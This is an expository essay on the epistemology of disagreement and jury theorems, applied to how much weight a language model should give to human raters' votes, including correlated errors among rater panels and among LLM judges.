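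Even if Enoch's argument holds for people, it doesn't help a developer choose between a model's answer and a rater's. The developer reached neither answer, so they can compare the track records of the model and the rater.

On Lackey's justificationist view, how much a person must revise a belief when a peer disagrees depends on how well justified the belief was to begin with. Ann's quick sum was only moderately well justified, so she must revise her belief in it, but she need not revise her belief that 2 + 2 = 4 if a friend insists the answer is 5. Justin describes Lackey as weighing a person's justification against her confidence that the other person is a peer, and as rejecting any general rule like the Independence principle.

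To test this, Justin describes a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her co-pilot points out that at their altitude they may be short of oxygen. Pilots who are short of oxygen feel perfectly clear-headed but get such calculations right only half the time. If strong justification could offset the warning, the pilot could dismiss it by relying on the calculation it casts doubt on. The example is a good reason to keep some version of the Independence principle, at least where the evidence concerns a fault that people can't detect in themselves.

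### Whether conciliationism defeats itself

Many capable philosophers reject conciliationism. If conciliationists regard these philosophers as peers, their own view seems to require them to lose confidence in it. Dixon (2024) makes this objection in *No Hope for Conciliationism* and argues that philosophers should abandon the view. Elga (2007) accepts the objection to any view that recommends giving ground on every subject. He defends a partial version that exempts disagreement about disagreement itself.

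Elga has a general argument for the exception, which otherwise looks like special pleading. He imagines a consumer magazine that recommends one toaster and also tells readers to trust a rival magazine, which recommends a different toaster. Nobody could follow all of this advice, so any coherent method for forming beliefs must avoid recommending a competitor over itself. The argument entitles conciliationists to an exception if their view is right, but it doesn't support the view itself, since the steadfast view is coherent in the same way. The problem also has a practical version, because a model trained to give way to every well-informed critic would have to give way to one who told it to ignore critics.

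### Two ways of combining credences

Suppose Ann's credence in a claim is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.3. Giving them equal weight could mean averaging the two:

(0.9 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.60

It could also mean multiplying their odds, which are 0.9/0.1 = 9 and 0.3/0.7 = 3/7:

9 × 3/7 = 27/7 ≈ 3.86, which is a credence of 3.86 / (1 + 3.86) ≈ 0.79

Both rules treat Ann and Ben alike, since swapping their credences would not change the result. Multiplying gives a result closer to Ann's credence because hers is further from 1/2. Kenny Easwaran and colleagues studied multiplicative rules in 2016. The two rules can also give different results when people agree, or when one of them is undecided.

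| Two credences | Average | Multiplied odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.92 and 0.91 | 0.915 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The fourth row uses Christensen's numbers. Someone reaches a credence of 0.92, after allowing for her own occasional mistakes, and then learns that a peer has reached 0.91. Averaging would make her slightly less confident, but Christensen thinks she should become more confident, since the peer's answer makes it less likely that she made a mistake. An average can't exceed the higher of the two credences, so averaging can't produce this increase. The last row is Kelly's example of an agnostic and an atheist considering whether God exists. Averaging in the agnostic's 0.5 raises the atheist's credence to 0.3, while multiplying leaves it unchanged because 0.5 counts as no evidence either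 way.

Multiplying the odds follows from Bayes' rule under certain assumptions. Ann's new odds are her old odds times a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that Ben would report 0.3 if the claim were true, divided by the probability that he would report 0.3 if it were false. That ratio is 3/7 if Ben started from even odds and is well calibrated, meaning that 30% of the claims he rates at 0.3 are true. His reasons must also be independent of Ann's, given whether the claim is true.

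If they shared starting odds other than even, the product of their current odds must be divided by the starting odds, which would otherwise count twice. Suppose both know that only one claim in ten of this kind is true, so the starting odds are 1/9. Each then finds separate evidence that raises their credence to 0.3. Their combined odds are (3/7 × 3/7) / (1/9) ≈ 1.65, a credence of 0.62. Together they should think the claim is probably true, although each alone thought it was probably false.

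Averaging makes more sense when Ann and Ben have read the same evidence and each credence is a rough estimate of how strongly it supports the claim. The average evens out their errors of judgement, while multiplying would count the evidence twice. If two forecasters each give rain a 90% chance from the same data, their agreement is no reason to raise it to 99%. Agreement can still strengthen a view based on shared evidence when the remaining doubt comes from separate mistakes in handling the evidence rather than from the evidence itself. Ann and Ben both see the same bill, for example, but their agreement makes an arithmetic slip less likely.

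Averaging also has a technical problem, because the result depends on whether people average before or after they update on new evidence. Suppose that Ann and Ben, at 0.9 and 0.3, both learn something that is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If they average first and then update, they reach 0.75. If they update first and then average, they reach 0.70. *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?* (Jehle and Fitelson, 2009) shows that several obvious ways of making the equal weight view precise are untenable, and arrives at versions it calls tenable but not necessarily desirable.

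### A model and its raters

A model and its raters almost never have the same evidence, and even scientists rarely do. In *The puzzle of scientific disagreement*, Cocchiaro and Trpin (2025) point out that peers in the strict sense would have to be almost identical. They prefer a looser account, on which researchers from two primate laboratories with quite different methods might still be peers. On Elga's definition, a model and a rater could likewise be peers about whether a historical claim is true, even if the model has absorbed thousands of texts and the rater has read one good book.

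A rater and a model that are peers on one question may not be peers on the next. A rater who has visited a town may know better than the model whether a description of it is out of date, but be far worse at checking an integral. A rater who skipped the end of an answer is poorly placed to judge whether its conclusion is right. A beginner rating an explanation has evidence the model lacks about whether it is easy for beginners to follow. In most of these cases one side is the better judge, so the argument for equal weight doesn't apply, though the other side's opinion may still deserve some weight.

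When one side has extra information, Elga's formula for what he calls a guru is a better guide than splitting the difference. A guru is someone whose judgement one trusts completely but who may lack some of one's own information. Elga's example is a weather forecaster who doesn't know that he has been secretly seeding the clouds. He should adopt the probability of rain that she would give if she knew:

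P(H | the guru's credences are P′) = P′(H | X)

Here H is the claim and X is the extra information. Elga says nobody deserves such complete trust in practice, but the idea is useful for the three-door problem. A vote alone for "it makes no difference" doesn't show what the raters would say after seeing every case listed, which is the important question. Developers could find out by showing raters the list and asking again.

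Two judges may also be equally reliable overall but not in a particular disagreement. Skipper and Steglich-Petersen, in *Group Disagreement*, measure reliability by averaging how often someone accepts a claim when it is true and how often they don't accept it when it is false. Suppose a lenient rater accepts 95% of correct answers but rejects only 45% of wrong ones, while a model gets 70% of both kinds right. Both average 70%, so by this measure they are peers. Suppose also that half the answers are correct and that the rater's and model's errors are independent. When the rater accepts an answer that the model rejects, the answer is correct about 43% of the time, so the model is slightly more likely to be right. When the rater rejects an answer that the model accepts, the answer is correct only about 21% of the time. The model should therefore give this rater's rejections much more weight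 than the rater's approvals.

The right response to a disagreement may also depend on whether anyone can investigate further. Cocchiaro and Trpin contrast two friends who disagree about whether a distant car was a Jeep or a Land Rover with two research teams who disagree about the cause of a rare disease. The friends should usually move toward each other's view, but the teams may do better to keep pursuing their own theories, since agreeing too early could leave both with the wrong one. This is a good reason for a model to keep testing a minority answer when it has the time and tools, but not to tell a user that the answer is more likely to be true.

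### Deferring to a better judge

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) considers the reverse case, in which a person has to decide whether to defer to a more accurate AI. On the view Lange calls AI preemptionism, the person replaces her own reasons with the AI's verdict. The argument for this is that if the AI has the better record, mixing in her own judgement can only make her less accurate. Lange rejects this and defends a total evidence view, on which the person should treat the AI's output as a weighty reason and combine it with her own. One of his worries is that doctors who defer completely may lose the skill they need to notice when the AI is wrong.

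Suppose an AI is right about 90% of yes-or-no diagnoses and a doctor about 70%, with independent errors. When they disagree, the AI is right with probability

(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 0.79

The doctor should side with the AI on either view, but she will be overconfident if she assumes it has its usual 90% chance of being right. Suppose instead that she has a test result the AI didn't have, and is right 95% of the time when she uses it. The AI's chance of being right when they disagree then falls to about 32%, so it would be a mistake to replace her judgement with the AI's.

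Lange's rule is that the person should defer by default, but should withhold or reconsider deference in any of four circumstances:

- the question is outside the field in which the AI has proved reliable
- there are signs of systematic bias or repeated errors
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees
- the person has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider

The same rule seems reasonable for a model facing better-informed raters, such as a panel of dermatologists judging its advice about a rash. It should normally defer to them, but perhaps not if the question depends on a drug interaction outside their field, or if they never saw the patient's list of medicines. The last exception needs care, because a fluent model can nearly always find something the raters may have missed. The Independence principle helps because it requires the model to have some reason, apart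 from the raters' "wrong" answer, to think they lacked the information.

Groups, such as the panel of dermatologists, can disagree in ways that individuals can't. Skipper and Steglich-Petersen give the example of two groups of three, in each of which two members believe a claim and the third doesn't. One group decides by majority vote and accepts the claim. The other lets the third member decide and rejects it. The groups disagree even though their members' opinions are split in the same way.

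One proposal is that when two groups are peers, both should adopt the result of a single vote among all their members, using the most suitable voting rule. Suppose five raters split three to two in favour of "it makes no difference", while three models all answer "switch". If the two group verdicts had equal weight, the result would be a tie. A majority vote among all eight judges favours "switch" by five to three. But a simple majority may not be the most suitable rule. If the three models learned the answer from the same source, for example, their votes should count for less than those of three judges who had each worked it out.

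## How much a majority of independent raters should count

A five-to-three majority of judges for "switch" doesn't by itself show how confident anyone should be in the result. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out the simplest case in 1785.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's premises, as Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets them out, are that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that every judge has the same probability p of choosing the correct one. This probability, the judge's competence, is above 1/2. The judges' errors are also independent, so one judge's mistake says nothing about another's. Under these premises, the probability that the majority is right rises as the number of judges increases, and it approaches 1. (The number is odd, to avoid ties.)

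Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time. Three judges are all right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right about 78% of the time. The same sum for other panels gives these values:

| Number of judges | Competence 0.7 | Competence 0.5 | Competence 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
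| 5 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

*The Epistemic Approach to Voting* (Procaccia, Singh and de Raaij, 2026) uses the law of large numbers to prove that if independent judges are each right with probability p, and p is above 1/2, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the panel grows. The share of correct votes settles near p, so in a large panel it is almost certain to be more than half.

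Adding two judges to a panel of one raises the probability of a right verdict from 0.70 to 0.784 when each judge is right with probability p = 0.7. The new judges correct a wrong verdict if the original judge is wrong and both of them are right, which has probability 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.147. They make a right verdict wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.063, so the net gain is 0.084. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) gives a recursion formula that extends this to panels of any size, and the gain is positive whenever p is above 1/2.

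When p is below 1/2, so that most raters are mistaken, adding raters makes the majority verdict less likely to be right. If nine judges are each right 30% of the time, their majority verdict is right only 10% of the time, and the majority of a large enough panel is almost certain to be wrong.

The theorem can also cover more than two answers. Christian List and Robert Goodin showed that if each judge is more likely to choose the correct answer than any particular wrong one, the most popular answer in a large enough panel is almost certain to be right. With three answers, a judge who chooses the correct one only 40% of the time and each of the others 30% of the time meets this condition.

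### What an observed vote is worth

Condorcet's theorem gives the probability, before anyone votes, that the majority will be right. A model that has the raters' votes can also use how they split. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely the majority is to be right given that split.

Suppose h raters say that a claim is true and k say that it is false. If the claim is true, the probability of those particular votes is p^h × (1 − p)^k. If it is false, the probability is (1 − p)^h × p^k. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, and most of the terms cancel:

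odds after the vote = odds before the vote × (p / (1 − p))^d, where d = h − k

The margin d is the number of votes for the claim minus the number against. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the example of 14 independent AI advisers, each right 70% of the time. Before the vote, their majority has a 93.8% chance of being right. If they then vote 8 to 6 for the claim, d is 2 and the odds that the majority is right are (0.7/0.3)² ≈ 5.4, so the chance falls to 84.5%.

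A vote of 2 to 0 would give the same 84.5%, because only the margin matters. List compares a jury that votes 12 to 0 with one that votes 507 to 493. The second verdict is more reliable because its margin is 14 rather than 12. If each juror is right 55% of the time, the credence is about 92% for the first verdict and 94% for the second.

This result is often unreliable in practice, because the formula assumes that we know p, the probability that each juror is right. If jurors were supposed to be right 90% of the time, a split of 507 to 493 would be strong evidence that they were not. Romeijn and Atkinson, in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, show that when competence is unknown, the size of the jury matters as well as the margin. Suppose a panel is equally likely to consist of raters who are right 90% of the time or of raters who are guessing. A vote of 3 to 0 makes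 the majority answer about 87% likely to be right. A vote of 8 to 5 has the same margin but makes the majority answer only about 51% likely to be right, because a panel of good raters would rarely split so evenly.

Some disagreement is normal even among good judges. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time will have at least two on each side in about 61% of cases, while their majority will be right more than 99.999% of the time. A model should therefore not treat a few dissenting votes as a sign that a panel has failed.

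The margin of a vote is also not enough to judge a claim by when raters are unusually lenient or strict. Suppose they accept 90% of true claims but reject only 60% of false ones. Each acceptance then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, while each rejection divides them by 0.6/0.1 = 6. Starting from even odds, a vote of 2 to 0 in favour leaves the claim 84% likely to be true. A vote of 4 to 2 has the same margin but leaves it only 42% likely, so the majority is probably wrong even though every rater is right more often than not.

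List also considers rules that accept a label only if a fixed share of raters agree. If raters are right 60% of the time, the share of a large panel that backs a correct answer will be close to 60%. A rule that requires two thirds would then reject almost every correct answer, however many raters the developers hired. A rule that requires a fixed margin of votes doesn't have this problem. With such raters and a starting probability of 50%, a margin of 12 votes is enough for a credence of 99%. If the starting probability were only 1%, the required margin would be 23.

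### Judges of unequal skill

When judges differ in competence, each vote multiplies the odds by that judge's own p/(1 − p). Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so the best rule is to give each judge a weight of

w = log(p / (1 − p))

and choose the answer with the greater total weight. This holds if the errors are independent and both answers start out equally likely. The rule is usually credited to Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and to the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, though Grofman and colleagues note that a 1961 dissertation on making digital systems reliable already contained it.

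If a judge's weight is the natural logarithm of their odds of being right, a judge who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, one who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who guesses has a weight of zero. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, consider a group with two members who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. One of the best members deciding alone is right 90% of the time, compared with 87.7% for a simple majority of all five and 92.7% for a weighted vote. The weighted vote follows the two best members when they agree and lets the other three break the tie when they don't.

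Sometimes one judge should outvote all the others. In a group with competences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the third member's weight exceeds the other two combined, so the best rule is to always follow that member. If the first member's competence rises to 0.65, the first two members together outweigh the third, and a simple majority becomes the best rule. The third member's weight stays the same because it depends only on that member's own competence.

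The average competence of a group doesn't determine how often its majority is right. Grofman and colleagues give the example of three judges, one who is always right and two who are each right 28% of the time. Their average is 52%, but the majority is right only 48% of the time, because at least one of the two weak judges also has to be right.

Developers rarely know how competent each rater is. Grofman and colleagues describe a way to estimate it without an answer key, by measuring how often each rater agrees with the majority. If the majority is nearly always right, a rater who agrees with it 80% of the time is probably right about 80% of the time. But on a set of problems like Monty Hall, which most people get wrong, this method would give the lowest score to the rater who got them right.

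### When a model should yield

A model can treat itself as one more judge. Suppose it is right 95% of the time and disagrees with raters who are each right 70% of the time. The odds for its own answer are 0.95/0.05 = 19. If four raters disagree with it and one agrees, the net three against it give odds of (0.7/0.3)³ ≈ 12.7 for the other answer, so the model should keep its own. A net four give odds of about 29.6, so it should yield.

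A model that keeps its answer should still lower its confidence. If three more raters disagree with the model than agree, its odds fall to 19/12.7 ≈ 1.5, and its credence falls from 95% to 60%. If the margin is four, its credence falls to 39%. A model that still reported 95% after four of its five raters disagreed would be badly overconfident, even though it was right to keep its answer.

The break-even margin is the model's weight divided by a rater's weight, which here is 2.94/0.85 ≈ 3.5. The table shows the smallest net number of opposing raters that should make a model defer.

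| Model is right | Raters right 60% | Raters right 70% | Raters right 80% | Raters right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 95% of the time | 8 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 99% of the time | 12 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

Even a very good model should yield to a few good raters if their errors are independent. For example, a model that is right 99% of the time should yield to three people who are each right 90% of the time if no other rater disagrees with them.

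These figures assume that both answers were equally likely before anyone judged them. If other evidence had already put the odds that the model's answer was right at one to four, the model's judgement would raise them to only 19/4 = 4.75, and two more raters against the answer than for it would be enough to overturn it. The figures also assume that raters' errors are independent of one another and of the model's. When judges share errors, extra votes count for less than in the table.

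Finally, the figures depend on how reliable the model and the raters are on the question in dispute. The raters' overall record can be a badly misleading guide to their reliability on that question. How a model could know its own reliability is a separate problem.

### Why average competence is the wrong input

In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann describe an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer on the CCTV footage. Jurors who are right in most trials will nearly all be wrong in this one, and a juror who is right may just not have been paying attention. Jurors' average accuracy over all trials doesn't show how likely they are to be right in a trial like this.

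Such cases make it hard to justify both of Condorcet's main premises at once. Across all trials, jurors may well be right more often than not, but their errors are not independent, because one juror's mistake is a sign that the evidence may have misled the others too. If we consider only trials with the same evidence, and hold fixed everything else that influences all the jurors, their errors become independent. But then the jurors must be right more often than not on that particular evidence, and with the CCTV footage they aren't.

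Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) therefore proved a theorem with weaker premises. It requires errors to be independent only once the shared circumstances are fixed. Competence may fall below 1/2 in some circumstances, but it must be at least as likely to be any given amount above 1/2 as the same amount below it, so a competence of 0.8 must be at least as likely as one of 0.2. Larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones, but their reliability no longer approaches 1. It approaches the probability that competence exceeds 1/2, plus half the probability that it equals 1/2.

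Suppose five questions in six are straightforward, and raters get each of them right 80% of the time. The sixth is misleading, and they get it right 20% of the time. Their average competence is exactly 70%, but a majority of them is less reliable than Condorcet's theorem would predict from that average:

| Number of raters | Predicted from an average of 70% | Actual reliability of the majority |
|---|---|---|
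| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Very many | 1.00 | 0.83 |

The effect on the break-even calculation is much larger. A net three of these raters give odds of about 4.7 rather than 12.7, and a net four give about 4.9 rather than 29.6. No number of them can give odds above 5, the odds that the question is straightforward. If the model is right 95% of the time on both kinds of question, it should keep its answer against any number of these raters, although its credence would fall to about 79%. If the model's 95% is also an average, it needs the same correction.

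The Monty Hall problem is a misleading question. About 8% of the letters vos Savant received from the public gave the right answer, and even allowing for who tends to write in, the share of people who would get it right was probably well below half. Each vote for "it makes no difference" would then be evidence for "switch", and the best weight for these raters would be negative. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that people who learned that they were systematically wrong could simply reverse their judgements. But it is hard for the model to know that a question is misleading, because under the Independence principle it can't infer this from the disputed answer.

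It may help if judges produce new evidence rather than reinterpreting the same evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of chemists who each run their own experiment to find out whether a liquid contains a certain molecule. Their results may still share a flaw, for example if the liquid's acidity interferes with every test, but another experiment adds information that another reading of the same report would not. Likewise, a school that played the three-door game would add new results, whereas another letter would mostly repeat old reasoning.

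A rater's average accuracy can also mislead when the truth is unusually specific. Dietrich and Spiekermann's example is the claim that someone ate exactly 139 corn flakes this morning, which will seem unlikely even if it is true. Suppose raters reject 98% of false claims of this kind but accept only 30% of true ones, and one such claim in 20 is true. They are right almost 95% of the time, mostly because they reject nearly everything. Each rejection divides the odds of the claim by only 0.98/0.7 = 1.4, whereas their average accuracy would suggest about 17. A model with good evidence for a surprising figure should therefore lose little confidence when one of these raters rejects it.

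### Whether to count heads at all

In *Beyond Numbers*, Boyer-Kassem rejects the assumption that the number of people who believe something matters. His argument covers factual questions on which judges can grade each answer in words, such as "good" or "poor", but can't all give precise probabilities. He thinks a group should collect these grades and compare them directly, because votes discard most of what the judges think.

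He imagines three scientists assessing two hypotheses:

| Scientist | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Fair | Good | B |
| Bob | Poor | Fair | B |
| Carmen | Excellent | Poor | A |

B wins the vote two to one. But A's grades, from best to worst, are excellent, fair and poor, while B's are good, fair and poor. A's top grade is higher and the other two are the same, so Boyer-Kassem thinks the group should prefer A.

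With three or more answers, the result of a vote can also depend on an answer that nobody expects to win. In his other example, four experts prefer A, three prefer B and two prefer C, so A wins. If C is withdrawn, its two supporters move to B, and B wins by five to four, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

His alternative is Majority Judgment, a voting rule designed by Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki. It gives each answer its median grade (the middle one when the grades are in order) and breaks ties using the grades around the middle. In the example of the scientists, both hypotheses have a median of "fair", and A wins the tie-break. Withdrawing C from the other example can't change the order of A and B, because each judge grades every answer separately.

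Condorcet's theorem shows that counting votes can lead to the truth, which seems an obvious objection. Boyer-Kassem replies that judges are rarely independent and that median grades have their own jury theorem. Michael Morreau proved in 2021 that the median grade of a large panel is almost certain to be correct if the judges grade independently and are not too biased, meaning that the gap between a judge's chances of grading too high and too low is smaller than the chance of grading correctly. For example, a judge who is right 30% of the time, too high 40% and too low 30% meets this condition.

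This weakens the case for votes when grades are available, but less so on yes-or-no questions, where Boyer-Kassem himself calls majority rule good. If every judge who gives a claim a higher grade gives its denial a lower one, the two rules always agree. He adds that real judges may not grade this way, since an unsure judge may call both a claim and its denial "good" hypotheses for further research. That seems a reason to ask judges how likely the claim is rather than how good a hypothesis it is.

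A more serious problem for Boyer-Kassem's view is that a median doesn't show how much evidence there is. The median is "likely" whether one rater or 20 independent raters grade an answer "likely", but the model should be much more confident when 20 do. His examples are good reasons to collect more than a bare vote, but they don't show that the number of independent raters is irrelevant to how far a model should revise its credence.

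Grades and numbers can also be combined. Suppose that four of the five raters in the Monty Hall example are only 60% confident in "it makes no difference", while the fifth has listed every case and is 95% confident in "switch". The median grade would still favour the four. But if the raters' confidence is well calibrated and their errors are independent, the four votes together give odds of 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1 to 1 for their answer, while the fifth gives odds of 19 to 1 for "switch", so "switch" is about 79% likely to be right. Asking for confidence would have helped much less with vos Savant's critics, because many of them were sure that she was wrong.

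## Why many agreeing judges can count as few

Most of vos Savant's critics made the same argument. If a thousand mathematicians send her the same argument, it isn't obvious whether she has a thousand pieces of evidence or one. The formula that multiplies the odds once for each net vote would count a thousand pieces, because it treats the mathematicians' errors as independent.

### Whether followers add evidence

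Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considered a layperson who has to choose between experts who disagree, when one side has more supporters. Suppose the popular expert is a guru whose followers believe whatever he does. What a follower adds depends on this ratio:

P(follower believes it | guru believes it and it is true) / P(follower believes it | guru believes it and it is false)

A devoted follower believes a claim whether it is true or false, so the probability that she believes it is 1 in both cases, and the ratio of the two probabilities is also 1. Her belief therefore doesn't change the odds that the claim is true, and adding a thousand followers like her wouldn't either. Kelly also held that the number of people who agree means little if their judgements aren't independent.

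Coady, in *When experts disagree*, calls the idea behind this argument the non-independence principle and denies that it is always true. It can fail, for instance, if followers are good at choosing whom to follow. Suppose two gurus disagree, and a student has a 60% chance of picking the one who is right. Even if she then repeats everything he says, her choice multiplies the odds that he is right by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

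Lackey argued in 2013 that people who rely on a source can still think for themselves, since they may watch for signs that it is unreliable and drop the belief if they find any. Suppose a source is right 70% of the time, and a reader accepts everything it gets right but catches 40% of its mistakes. Her agreement multiplies the odds that the source is right by 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67, which raises the probability from 70% to 80%. Agreement from an independent judge who was also right 70% of the time would raise it to 84%. The reader's vote is therefore worth more than half of an independent one, even though she started with no opinion of her own. Goldman's argument is correct about followers who would believe anything, but few raters are like that.

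Barnett (2019), in *Belief dependence*, proposes a test based on predictability rather than on sources. If an observer could have predicted with certainty that any number of thinkers would agree, their shared belief is only as much evidence as one of them believing it alone. This covers the guru's followers, and also two faultless calculators that have never been connected, since the second calculator's answer adds no information. The critical reader passes the test because she had a 12% chance of disagreeing with her source. But a reader who rejected 12% of the source's claims at random would be just as hard to predict, and her agreement would add no evidence. Barnett presents predictability as one important factor among others, which seems right. It also matters whether a reader would have been more likely to disagree if the claim had been false.

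### Copying, shared evidence and shared bias

Judges can be dependent because they copy one another, rely on the same evidence, or tend to make the same mistakes. These causes have different remedies, so it helps to distinguish them.

Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, models voters who each adopt one leader's opinion with probability π and otherwise judge alone. Everyone, including the leader, is equally competent. Two voters' errors are linked only if both copy, so the correlation between their votes is π². Suppose voters are right 70% of the time when they judge alone. When the leader is wrong, the share of a large panel that votes correctly is (1 − π) × 0.7, which falls below half once π exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. Above that level, a large panel is right only when its leader is, so it does no better than one person. This is true of voters who copy half the time, even though the correlation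 between their votes is only 0.25. Developers can prevent much of this copying by collecting each vote before the voter has seen anyone else's, although judges who start out independent may still conform once they discuss a question.

Separating the judges doesn't help if they all have the same bad evidence. Five doctors who separately read a mislabelled X-ray may all diagnose the wrong patient, even if they all reason well. Aksu (2026) proves in *Odds Law* that a set of checks based on the same evidence can't be more reliable than the best single decision based on it. More doctors would reduce the risk of misreading the image, but only a new X-ray or checking the records would expose the wrong label.

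Shared bias can affect people who have never met and have no evidence in common. Vos Savant's critics didn't need to copy one another to conclude that the two closed doors were equally likely to hide the car. In such cases, a developer needs judges who think differently, or a method that doesn't rely on the shared intuition, such as listing every case.

How often judges are wrong together is a better sign of dependence than how often they agree. Two independent judges who are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions, mostly because they are both right, so agreement alone doesn't show dependence. They should both be wrong on 1% of the questions.

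### The effective number of votes

The usual measure of dependence starts with the correlation r between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always err together. If n independent judges are each right with probability p, the share of them who are right varies from question to question with a variance of p(1 − p)/n. If every pair of judges has a correlation of r, the variance is larger:

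variance of the share = (p(1 − p) / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges whose share would vary this much:

effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As the panel grows, this number approaches but never exceeds 1/r. In Aksu's example, the vote share of a thousand judges with a correlation of 0.1 varies about as much as that of ten independent judges.

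The effective number describes how much the vote share varies, not how likely a particular verdict is to be right. Putting it into the margin formula treats nine judges with an effective number of three as if they gave the same odds as three independent judges, which can be badly wrong.

Suppose nine raters are each right 70% of the time on questions with two possible answers, both equally likely at the start. On 10% of questions they all share a misconception and give the same wrong answer. On the rest their errors are independent, and each rater is right with probability 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.778. If all nine give the same answer, there are two ways it could have happened:

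all nine right: 0.9 × 0.778⁹ ≈ 0.094

all nine wrong: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222⁹ ≈ 0.100

The odds that a unanimous answer is right are 0.094/0.100 ≈ 0.94, slightly worse than a coin toss. If all the raters' errors were independent, the odds would be (0.7/0.3)⁹ ≈ 2,050. If eight raters agree and one does not, all nine can't have had the misconception, so the odds that the eight are right are (0.778/0.222)⁷ ≈ 6,400.

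In a different hypothetical panel, each of the nine raters is also right 70% of the time. About 38% of questions are so easy that all nine get them right, and on the rest each rater is right about 52% of the time, independently of the others. The correlation between two raters' errors is 0.26 in both panels, so both have 2.9 effective votes.

| | Independent errors | Shared misconception | Shared easy questions |
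|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Odds for a 9 to 0 verdict | 2,050 | 0.94 | about 440 |
| Odds for an 8 to 1 verdict | 377 | 6,400 | 1.7 |
| Odds for a 7 to 2 verdict | 69 | 525 | 1.4 |
| How often the majority is right | 90% | 87% | 72% |

Two panels with the same competence and the same effective number of votes can therefore call for opposite responses. The model should distrust unanimity and trust a near-unanimous vote in the case of the misconception, but trust unanimity and largely ignore anything less in the case of the easy questions. Overall, one panel's majority is right well above 78% of the time, the rate for a majority of three independent raters, and the other's is right less often than that.

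Suppose a model disagrees with the panel in the middle column, and the model is right 95% of the time whether or not the raters share a misconception. If all nine raters disagree with it, the model should keep its answer with about the same confidence as before, but if only eight do, it should defer to them.

### Suspicious unanimity

Even a much rarer misconception would greatly reduce the odds that a unanimous verdict is right. If the nine raters shared one on 1% of questions, and were still right 70% of the time overall, the odds would be about 4.4 to 1. If they shared one on 0.1% of questions, the odds would be about 40 to 1, still far below the 2,050 to 1 for independent raters. When nine fairly weak raters all agree, even an unlikely common cause may be a better explanation than nine separate successes.

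Extra agreement can also be a bad sign. If raters share a misconception on 10% of questions, the odds that one rater's answer is right might be 2.3 to 1. The odds rise to 3.9 when three raters all agree, but fall to 2.5 with five and 0.94 with nine. Lachlan Gunn and colleagues made this argument in 2016 about witnesses who pick the same suspect from a police line-up. Witnesses make mistakes, so if a long series all choose the same man, something may be wrong with the line-up.

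The argument depends on how accurate the judges are. If raters without a misconception were right 99% of the time, nine of them would normally agree, so unanimity would not be surprising. The argument also depends on when shared errors occur. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, study panels that approve or reject items. They show that if errors are more strongly correlated on bad items than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality, because the whole panel may have wrongly approved a bad item.

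### How often models are wrong together

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors were correlated among nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

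All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The models gave a unanimous answer on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same quality. Their unanimity was therefore much weaker evidence than it would have been from independent judges, but it wasn't a warning sign, as it was in the misconception example. The models were right 90.9% of the time when they were unanimous, while their majority was right only 63.1% of the time when any of them disagreed.

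"Wrong" here means that a model disagreed with most of the people, which is a problem when the question is whether majorities can be trusted. Kohli selected equal numbers of pairs on which people had agreed closely, moderately and hardly at all, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. It had 1.99 on RewardBench, a test in which judges choose the better of two answers and the correct choice is fixed in advance.

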